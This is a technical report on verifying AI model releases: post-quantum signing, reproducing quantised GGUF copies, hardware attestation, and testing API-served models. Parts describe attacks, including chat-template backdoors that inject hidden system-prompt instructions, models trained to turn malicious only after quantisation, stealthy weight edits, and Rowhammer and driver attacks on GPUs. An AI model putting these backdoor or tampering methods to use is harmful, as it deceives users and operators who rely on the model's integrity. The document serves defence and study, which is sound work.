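### Signatures that outlast their algorithms

A hospital may run the same model for ten years, and a court may want to know fifteen years from now which version it ran. The model's signature has to remain reliable for that long, but the signing algorithm may become insecure before then. The signing keys that Sigstore's documentation describes for version 1.1.1 use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. The computer's owner could then sign any model in the publisher's name with an old date, and nobody could tell the forgery from a genuine old release by the signature alone.

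The publisher therefore has to act before the algorithm fails. It can sign the old manifest again with a newer algorithm, or obtain a timestamp that relies on one and proves the manifest existed while the old signature was still trustworthy. If a log is stored as a hash tree, one new signature on the root preserves the evidence for millions of entries, because quantum computers are expected to weaken hash functions much less than elliptic curves. NIST uses the term "cryptographic agility" for the ability to replace algorithms while systems keep working. OMS has some of this ability because it doesn't prescribe one kind of key, but an organisation that relies on the elliptic-curve keys in the documentation does not yet meet the agencies' request for quantum-resistant signatures.

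*The NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Project* (Moody, 2026) points to two finished NIST standards for such signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of ML-DSA rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA needs only a secure hash function, and the simplest hash-based scheme shows why this is enough. For each of the 256 bits of a digest, the signer creates two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published hashes. To sign a different digest, a forger would need secrets that the signer has not revealed, and would have to reverse the hash function to find them.

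Such a key is safe for only one signature, since a second would reveal more of the secrets. SLH-DSA combines very many small keys in hash trees, so the publisher has one short public key and doesn't need to track which small keys it has used. Its signatures are large, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes for ML-DSA and 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. This matters for a website that signs thousands of messages a second, but hardly for a publisher that signs one manifest for a 140-gigabyte model. In April 2026 NIST published a draft with additional versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make a limited number of signatures, which suits the signing of releases well.

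The choice between the two standards became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found (The Record, *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it remained confident in its standards.

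ML-DSA signatures therefore remain valid, and publishers do not have to withdraw them. But the results weaken the case for relying on ML-DSA alone for evidence that has to last for decades. They do not affect SLH-DSA, which does not use lattices. NIST had been preparing for such a possibility. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), it moved nine more signature schemes to the next round of evaluation in May, and only one of them uses lattices.

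Relying on elliptic curves alone until the lattice question is settled would be a poor response. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch away from current cryptography because of separate, unpublished discoveries, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Months earlier, Bernstein (2026) had used estimates of how many keys attackers could break in a given year to argue for combining elliptic-curve and post-quantum signatures. If the recipient requires both signatures to be valid, a forger has to break both algorithms.

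The strongest way to sign a model release at present is probably to use both an elliptic-curve signature, which existing software can check, and an SLH-DSA signature. Together they add less than 51 kilobytes. This protects only recipients whose software requires both, because otherwise an attacker who has broken elliptic-curve cryptography could leave out the SLH-DSA signature and pass the elliptic-curve check.

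## Checking converted and compressed copies of a model

A signed manifest protects the files that a developer released, but many people run a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at a little over 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most users download a quantised copy instead of making one, and the person who made it is usually not the model's developer. Many of these copies are in GGUF, a single-file format used by the programs llama.cpp and ollama.

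Quantisation changes the weights, so the copy's digest can't match the one in the developer's manifest. Users therefore can't use the developer's signature to check whether the converter planted a backdoor in the copy or damaged it by mistake.

### How software distributors solved a similar problem

Programmers write source code, but users run a program that a compiler has translated from it. Someone who reviews the source can't see a change that an intruder makes during compilation, as in the SolarWinds attack. Reproducible builds make such changes detectable. A package is reproducible if compiling identical source code in the same build environment always gives a bit-identical result, according to heise online's *Debian 14*. Anyone can then compile the source again and compare digests, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered package.

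This took over a decade of work. Compilers and packaging tools used to insert timestamps and folder names, and to add files in arbitrary order, so two builds rarely matched even when nobody had tampered with them. Developers removed most of these differences and recorded the rest of the build environment so that others could recreate it. Van Baal-Ilić reported on the news feed of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, that over 95% of its "trixie" release was reproducible on standard PC processors. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks packages from entering the next release if they are new and cannot be reproduced, or if they were reproducible before and no longer are. Gevers (2026) said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions, which he hoped would become fewer.

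### How many GGUF files can an outsider reproduce?

Liu and Tsai asked the same question about quantised models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, and checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything that a stranger would need to make the same file again:

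- the full-precision weights;
- the conversion program and its version;
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one (statistics from running the model on sample text, which show which weights matter most);
- the environment in which somebody built the conversion program, such as the compiler and the type of processor.

None of the 198 repositories passed. The weights and the importance matrix were available for 148, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights. All 198 lacked the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Of these, 19 stated the llama.cpp release, one gave some of the build settings, and none named a compiler or processor type.

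None of the 198 files passed, but the problem is less serious than that result suggests. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. For 44 of the files, mostly in simpler formats, Liu and Tsai did not show that the missing record would prevent anyone from reproducing them. A verifier can also try several likely environments and accept the file if one attempt matches.

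They tested this on eight files, two from each of four repositories by a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one file. After adding two settings that the cards left out, they reproduced seven.

One of the settings was the recipe. The name "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify it, because converters can store some of a model's tensors (its separate arrays of weights) at higher precision than the standard preset does. This publisher had done so without mentioning it on the card. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantised versions of the smallest model. They reproduced none using only the format name, but all 23 once they copied the recipe from the header of each published file. The other setting concerned how the conversion program rounds numbers.

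### Why a compiler setting changes the weights

The common GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. For each weight w the converter stores a short whole number q, and for each block it stores a shared scale s, so that

w ≈ s × q

Some formats also store an offset for the block. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes q = 7, which the program later reads as 0.14. The converter chooses the scale by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the smallest total error.

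Calculating the error involves many steps of the form a × b + c. A processor can round the product and then round the sum, or it can multiply and add in one "fused" operation and round only once. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, and a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. With two roundings, the processor calculates 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. With one, it calculates 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088. Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is tiny, but when two scales are almost equally good, it can change which one the converter chooses. The converter then stores a different scale and often different values of q.

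The compiler that builds the conversion program determines which operations are fused. According to Intel's documentation, its C++ compiler fuses operations by default, which may give more precise results. GCC, another common compiler, also permits fusing by default, and kristerw (2021), in *-ffp-contract=fast*, explains that other optimisations affect which calculations it fuses. The problem also occurs outside AI. *Should -ffp-contract=off the default on GCC?*, a message on the GCC mailing list, describes an application whose results differed on Arm processors until its developers rebuilt it with fusing switched off.

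Liu and Tsai's eight files show the effect. Their x86 build, for the kind of processor in most PCs, did not use fused operations by default, whereas their Arm build did:

| What the verifier used | Reproduced on x86 | Reproduced on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Card and recipe, default compiler settings | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Card and recipe, fusing switched off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

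The file they could not reproduce on either processor came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the conversion program to the exact processor it is built on. They tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. Two other files failed only on Arm, each because of a single tensor with all-zero blocks. The two processors stored different bytes for these blocks, although both versions decode to zero.

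In a test on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching off fusing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. The ggufpacker project had already found the cause and the remedy, and a proposal to switch fusing off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. If llama.cpp adopts it, verifiers will have to guess much less when checking new files. The change won't affect files already published, but a verifier who finds the right environment can still check them.

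The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The converter therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just the sample text.

### What a converter's signature proves

The developer's signature covers the source weights W, and the converter can sign the quantised file Q, but neither signature shows that Q came from W. The converter's signature would prove only that the holder of the converter's key approved Q, and a converter who had planted a backdoor could produce an equally valid one.

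If the developer makes and signs the quantised copies too, users have to trust only one party. But developers don't offer every format that users want, and an intruder could still alter a copy during conversion. To check a copy independently, somebody has to repeat the conversion T with the same recipe θ, importance matrix C, environment E and non-weight components M, such as the tokenizer:

Q′ = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

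If H(Q′) = H(Q), the file is a faithful conversion of W. If the digests differ, the converter may have tampered with the file, or the verifier may have used a different compiler. A mismatch is therefore evidence of tampering only if every honest conversion gives the same result, or if the verifier can recreate the converter's environment.

A verifier might prefer to tolerate small differences, and Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide within such a tolerance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the choice of compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them only slightly. Random tampering moved each affected weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test could usually tell the two apart. But a test lenient enough to accept all the honest differences they measured would also accept about two million small random edits. They also tried a targeted change, slightly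 altering only the weights for one word. This made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistics detected it. A test with a tolerance may be enough to catch accidents and careless attackers, but catching someone who knows the test requires an exact comparison.

### Why spot checks are not enough

Checking a random sample of a file sounds cheaper than converting the whole model again. Suppose a share p of the file's blocks has been altered and the verifier checks k random blocks. Each check misses the alterations with probability 1 − p, so for a sample that is small compared with the file,

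P(all k checks miss) = (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be at most 0.05:

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If the attacker altered one block in 10,000, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks, a small fraction of the about 27 million blocks of 256 weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the attacker chooses how many blocks to alter. If only 100 blocks in the same model are altered, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks.

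The change to the word "hot" was much smaller. The weights for one word in that model fill only 6 of about 6 million blocks, so 30,000 checks would find the change about 3% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the verifier would have to check nearly 40% of the file.

For each check, the verifier also needs evidence that the block belongs to the published file. With a hash tree, this evidence takes about 800 bytes per block, or some 0.65 gigabytes for 810,000 separate checks. The verifier needs the matching part of the source weights too. If the developer published only an ordinary digest of the source file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to authenticate that part, and might as well then repeat the whole conversion. Spot checks are useful against widespread damage, such as a faulty conversion, but are a poor defence against a small backdoor.

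### Signed weights with unsigned templates

A model whose weights were copied faithfully can still behave differently if somebody changes its chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the form the model expects. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker can change it with ordinary editing tools. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor in which the altered template silently adds instructions to the system prompt, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

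A digest of the whole GGUF file would reveal an edit to the template, but a comparison of the weights alone would not. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their eight files because llama.cpp's converter writes the importance matrix's local file path into the metadata, so even honest copies can differ there. Anyone using their method therefore has to check the template separately.

The August 2026 study *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what happens when a publisher signs a model's weights but not the wrapper (the script that formats prompts and answers) or its configuration file. The researchers altered the wrapper and the configuration file so that together they added a harmless banner to the model's answers. Without defences, the change worked in 90% to 100% of cases across fifteen models. With only the weights signed, it still worked in 73% to 82%. The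 drop is puzzling, because signing the weights has no effect on a separate script, and the researchers attribute all failures to the way the outputs were displayed, parsed or filtered. The high success rate is more credible than the drop. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a customer who ran an ordinary benchmark would probably not have noticed the change.

Signing the whole release would prevent this attack, but some applications have to change their wrappers after release. For these, the researchers propose comparing the wrapper with an approved digest whenever the model runs, and logging which version produced each answer. In their tests, this added less than 0.5% to the response time. Whoever approves a new digest has as much control over the model's answers as the person who signed the release.

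### Signing a model again after each update

Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular task, also produces weights that the original signature doesn't cover. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) criticise current tools for treating a model as a single object, so that if a developer changes a few layers, the tools digest and sign the entire model again. This matters little for one model, but a large company may keep thousands of variants. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each. At the speed Dhekne measured, the same check would take about 18 days.

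They propose a hash tree for such updates. If an update changes 700 of the 35,000 pieces of a 140-gigabyte model, the software has to read 2.8 gigabytes instead of 140, and the developer signs one new root. The saving depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Retraining all the layers changes nearly every piece, so a hash tree then saves almost nothing.

Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program loads alongside the model. The developer can sign the adapter in moments, but the signed manifest must also contain the digest of the base model, because the same adapter can behave differently on a different base model.

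Quantised copies benefit less from incremental signing. A change in an early layer alters the inputs to every later layer, and so alters the importance matrix. If the converter recalculates the matrix, even tensors that the update did not change may be quantised differently. The converter may therefore have to replace and sign much of the quantised file after a small update.

### What a complete manifest would record

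For a quantised copy, the converter would have to sign a manifest that contains:

- the digest of the full-precision weights and, for a fine-tuned model, the digests of the base model and any adapter;
- the recipe, tensor by tensor;
- the digest of the importance matrix, with the matrix itself available for download;
- the release of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor;
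- the digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata;
- the digest of the finished file.

Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and provenance standards they examined requires the importance matrix or enough detail to rebuild the conversion program. One draft includes a digest of the program, which identifies it but isn't enough to build an equivalent on another computer. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders repeat each conversion and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users could look up a file without downloading the source weights. Some conversion methods run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results. For these, the copy could instead be linked to its source by attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

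### When the source weights are malicious

All of this assumes that the source weights are safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker can exploit that assumption by training a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after an honest conversion to GGUF. The attack worked on three popular models and nine GGUF formats. The full-precision and converted versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content that the attacker had chosen, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to repeat the attack on a smaller model did not produce a working backdoor, so the attack may take some skill.

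Exact re-derivation can't detect this attack, because the converter did nothing wrong. The developer's signature is valid, and every rebuilder gets the same malicious file. Re-derivation could similarly miss a converter's choice of an importance matrix that distorts the model, because the manifest only shows which matrix the converter used.

An evaluator who tests only the full-precision model could therefore approve a release that is harmful in the form most people run. The evaluator should also test the quantised copies, in each format the organisation plans to use. Testing them would also catch accidental errors. Patodiya, whose 2026 study Liu and Tsai cite, tested 327 GGUF files and found silent defects even in official ones. Other users can then confirm by exact re-derivation that their copy is the one the evaluator tested, or a faithful conversion from the same source.

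## Proving that a running model is unaltered

A file can match its signed manifest while users get answers from a different model. The server may have loaded another file, somebody may have altered the weights in memory after the check, or the software that runs the model may have changed. Sentry's check on the GPU shows that the weights were correct when the server loaded them, but the server may then keep them in memory for weeks. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't see the file or the memory.

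### How memory can change without a write

Computers and GPUs store a running model in DRAM, a type of memory that holds each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every cell many times a second. Reading one row of cells disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so often that a bit in a neighbouring row flips before the next refresh. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the neighbouring row.

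Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits to detect and repair such flips. The simplest code of the usual kind stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

- If one bit of 0000 flips, the hardware reads 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores 0000.
- If two bits flip, it reads 0011, which is equally close to both. The hardware reports an error that it can't correct.
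- If three bits flip, it reads 0111. The hardware assumes that one bit of 1111 has flipped, "repairs" the only correct bit that was left, and reports a successful correction.

Real codes need much less extra memory, but they have the same limits.

### From eight flipped bits to hundreds of thousands

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that it also works on a separate graphics card. With ECC switched off, they tested NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

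Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models' weights were stored in a 16-bit format, in which changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits of a weight had almost no effect. The attacker did not need administrator rights, but had to run an ordinary program on the same card as the victim and influence where the victim's weights were placed in memory.

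In April 2026, three research teams used flipped bits to take over the whole computer. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what part of memory each program can reach. If the right bit in a page table flips, a program can gain access to the tables and then to everything else. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the computer's IOMMU is off, as it is by default in many machines. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

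The third attack works even when the IOMMU is on. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values written by the GPU without checking them. An attacker who controls the GPU can therefore attack the driver, which runs with full privileges on the main processor, by writing to memory that the IOMMU allows the GPU to use.

GPUBreach also shows why checking the weights is not enough. The researchers altered one branch instruction, out of 5,436 candidates, in the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices. Accuracy in five image models fell to about 0.1%, while the running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were unchanged, so their digest would still have matched.

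The researchers call this attack stealthy, and its cause is hard to detect, but an operator would soon notice its effect, because 0.1% accuracy is no better than random guessing among a thousand labels. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, these experiments showed sabotage. But an attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory could also replace the weights with ones that behave normally until a trigger phrase appears, which would be much harder to notice.

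### Why error correction stopped being enough

ECC defeated all four of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it in 2025. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that some newer cards have ECC inside the memory chips and switch it on automatically, but owners of older cards have to check the setting themselves. On the A6000, ECC slows AI work by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory, so some cloud providers leave it off.

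The fifth attack got past it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. Across four banks on each card, they also counted 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three had. They infer that each of the A6000's check codes covers 16 bytes of data.

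A rough calculation explains why more flips defeat ECC. If N flips fall at random into B blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is

pairs ≈ N² / (2B)

The four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks of 16 bytes. The 57,247 flips that GPUThor caused should produce about 49 pairs, and the researchers found 53. On the A5000, the expected number was about 266, and they found 306. GPUHammer's method, repeated on the same A6000, caused only 22 flips, which should produce practically no pairs. The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so 2,600 times as many flips should produce nearly seven million times as many pairs.

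These counts all come from tests with ECC off, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* presents the 387 double and two triple flips as results with ECC on. The researchers could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that did not offer the option. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors on the A6000 that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to a wrong value without warning.

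Programs on the GPU kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after a detected error that should have stopped the attack. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough for the researchers to gain full control of the computer. With the silent triple flip, they gained control even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

| Attack | Cards | ECC | IOMMU | What the researchers showed |
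|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not involved | One flip ruins a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000; GeForge also on RTX 3060 | Not in use | Off | Control of the whole computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On | The same, and altered GPU code |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | On | Off, or on with a triple flip | Control despite ECC |

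All of these attackers could run their own code on the card. Another tenant on a shared card can do this, as can a malicious software package on an unshared card, but a customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't. GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards with HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre GPUs, or with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The largest models mostly run on HBM cards, so nobody has yet shown this attack on the hardware that serves them. This doesn't show that the hardware is safe, because some of that memory corrects single flips internally and can hide them from a tester.

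NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, passed it on to the sites that run its machines:

- switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, and don't rely on ECC alone;
- use data-centre cards where more assurance is needed;
- monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows;
- review who shares a GPU with whom.

A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. Monitoring also has gaps. In the GPUThor tests, the corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple bit flip doesn't cause the GPU to replace the affected memory row.

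Sentry's method is fast enough for an operator to rehash the weights in GPU memory every few minutes, which would catch a random fault or a crude attack. However, someone who controls the GPU can alter the checking program as well as the weights. The operator's customers would also have to trust the operator to report the result truthfully.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation replaces the operator's word with a signed statement from hardware about which software it loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's version for servers, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe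 the Intel process in detail. With a GPU and an encrypted model added, it works roughly like this:

1. Measure the software. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a digest of its initial contents. As the operating system and applications load, the machine adds their digests to registers that software can extend but not overwrite: r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component)). The final value is right only if the same components loaded in the same order.
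2. Send a fresh challenge. The customer's software sends a random number n. The virtual machine puts it into a 64-byte field of the report, and can combine it with the public key pk of its encrypted connection, as H(n ‖ pk). An attacker then can't replay an old report, or use a genuine report for a connection to another machine.
3. Sign the report. An Intel program inside the processor signs the measurements and the 64-byte field with an attestation key. A second Intel program vouches for that key with another key derived from the chip, for which Intel issues a certificate. The GPU supplies its own signed report.
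4. Compare the report with the expected values. The customer's software checks the signatures, the challenge and the measurements. The expected digest has to come from somebody the customer trusts or from a reproducible build, as with Debian's packages.
5. Release the keys. The model's owner stores the weights in encrypted form and sends the decryption key only to a machine that has passed. A server with altered software gets a file it can't read.

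In step 4, the expected value can be the hardest part to obtain. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used to run a closed-source layer inside its confidential virtual machines. Customers received a genuine digest of this layer but couldn't calculate the expected digest because they didn't have the source code.

Attestation measurements do not automatically include the weights, which usually load later as data. The measured software therefore has to check the weights against a signed manifest and refuse any that don't match. A customer who trusts that software can then conclude from its digest that the right weights were loaded. If the software instead loads whatever file the operator specifies, the attestation proves very little about the model.

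### What it costs on current hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of the same server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
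| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, with a common serving program as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations on the GPU ran as fast with protection as without it. The slowdown came from encrypted communication with the main processor and between GPUs. Submitting one job to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a test program that submitted 181 jobs for each step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one job, protection made it take only 1.04 times as long. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data, and software settings can't remove that delay.

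Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology's overhead is low, but they write that NVIDIA has independently reported similarly low figures. They did not measure the time for attestation or for starting a protected machine. Their measured transfer rate of about 10 gigabytes a second suggests that loading 140 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would take at least 14 seconds. Attestation is quick. Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that checking an Intel TDX report takes about 14 milliseconds.

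Lost speed is therefore no longer a reasonable ground for a supplier that serves a model to refuse attestation, although the supplier may need engineers who can configure the software. For training, however, a 10% to 13% loss of speed is a serious expense.

### Stolen attestation keys

Memory encryption in current TEEs always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes, a weakness that someone with physical access can exploit. Sakurai describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a memory module and its slot. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets from its patterns. In Battering RAM, the device makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000.

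On Intel's systems the attestation key is in main memory, so an attacker can extract it and sign a report for any software. The report would pass every check in step 4, and the model's owner would then send the attacker the decryption key. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attack from their products' security guarantees, and a proper fix requires new processors.

Until then, a customer can ask for proof that the machine is in a place where outsiders can't open it. An ordinary attestation report shows only that the processor is genuine, and that processor could be in a garage. Several proposals add the missing link:

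| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip (TPM) | Prototype on Intel processors in Google's cloud |
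| TEE Anchor (Sakurai) | Any organisation that manages the machine | Intel and AMD, and Arm in emulation |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The customer's software checks the normal attestation report, then compares its identifier with the one in the certificate. The check works even if an attestation key is stolen, because the processor's manufacturer has certified that key for one chip. Someone who breaks open their own machine can forge reports only under that machine's identifier, which the organisation has never signed. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for getting a signed report from a TPM, a delay that matters little if the customer checks once per session.

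These certificates show who manages a machine, so they are only as reliable as that organisation's physical security and records. If somebody steals a machine, its certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a large cloud provider would not attack its own hardware, because the damage to its reputation would exceed the gain. That is plausible when the provider rents machines to an AI company it doesn't control. But an AI company that runs its own data centre signs its own certificates, and it is the organisation that the customer wanted to check.

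### Trust in the manufacturer

The customer also has to trust the companies that make the chips. If Intel's certification key leaked, or a government forced Intel to misuse it, somebody could create a certificate for a processor that doesn't exist. A customer whose model runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU has to trust both companies, because each certifies its own chip and a failure at either could be enough to deceive the customer.

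Two signers help only if both vouch for the same thing. In Data Center Execution Assurance, the processor and the TPM each record what the virtual machine loaded, and the customer compares the two records. A forger would therefore need false evidence from the manufacturer and matching evidence from the cloud provider. TEE Anchor and Intel's ownership certificates don't offer this protection, because a forger with Intel's certification key could copy the identifier of one of the organisation's chips.

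Attestation reduces the number of people who could change the model unnoticed, although it always requires some trust in the chip manufacturer. Customers of an ordinary server already trust the same chip companies, as well as the operator and its staff.

### What can change after launch

A program with a security flaw has the same digest before and after somebody exploits the flaw. For example, a customer who expected the version of the NVIDIA driver that GPUBreach attacked would have accepted its measurement. The fresh challenge proves only that the report is new, and the measurements in it may date from when the machine started weeks ago.

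Operators can narrow this gap. On Intel's systems, software can record later events, such as the loading of a new adapter, in the extendable registers, but it records only events its programmers anticipated. Rezabek and colleagues found nothing comparable on AMD's current systems, which measure only the launch. Operators can also build the virtual machine with a read-only disk and no remote login, which leaves few legitimate ways to change it. Restarting it often also helps, because a restart removes an intruder who exists only in memory, though the intruder can return if the flaw that let them in is still there.

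Nobody seems to know yet whether confidential computing would stop Rowhammer on a vulnerable GPU, and the GPUBreach study lists the question as open. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar point out that confidential computing gives a whole GPU to one customer, which keeps other tenants' programs off the card. The four workstation cards that GPUThor attacked don't offer confidential computing.

Like a signature, attestation also can't tell a customer whether the approved model was a good one.

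### What a customer with only an API can test

If a supplier runs its model in a TEE, the customer's software can check the attestation report before sending a prompt. Most customers don't have that option and see only the text they receive. They can still test whether that text comes from the model they expect.

The difficulty is that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two honest answers to the same prompt usually differ. The customer therefore has to compare two collections of answers: one from a trusted copy of the model, x, and one from the API, y. One way is to choose a measure of similarity k, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculate

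D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both collections come from the same model, answers from different collections are on average as similar as answers from the same collection, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D can become by chance, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a test of this type. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected changes such as quantisation with a median probability of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A supplier may have quantised the model to save money, added a system prompt, or made a mistake in its settings,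 so the result doesn't show that these 11 suppliers cheated.

Meta's weights are public, so the researchers had a trusted copy to compare against. A customer of a closed model has only the answers it saved when it first tested the service. Comparing new answers with these can show that the service has changed, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with. Whether the supplier had to announce the change depends on the contract.

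False alarms become a problem if the customer tests often. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but the test would miss more real changes unless the customer collected more answers.

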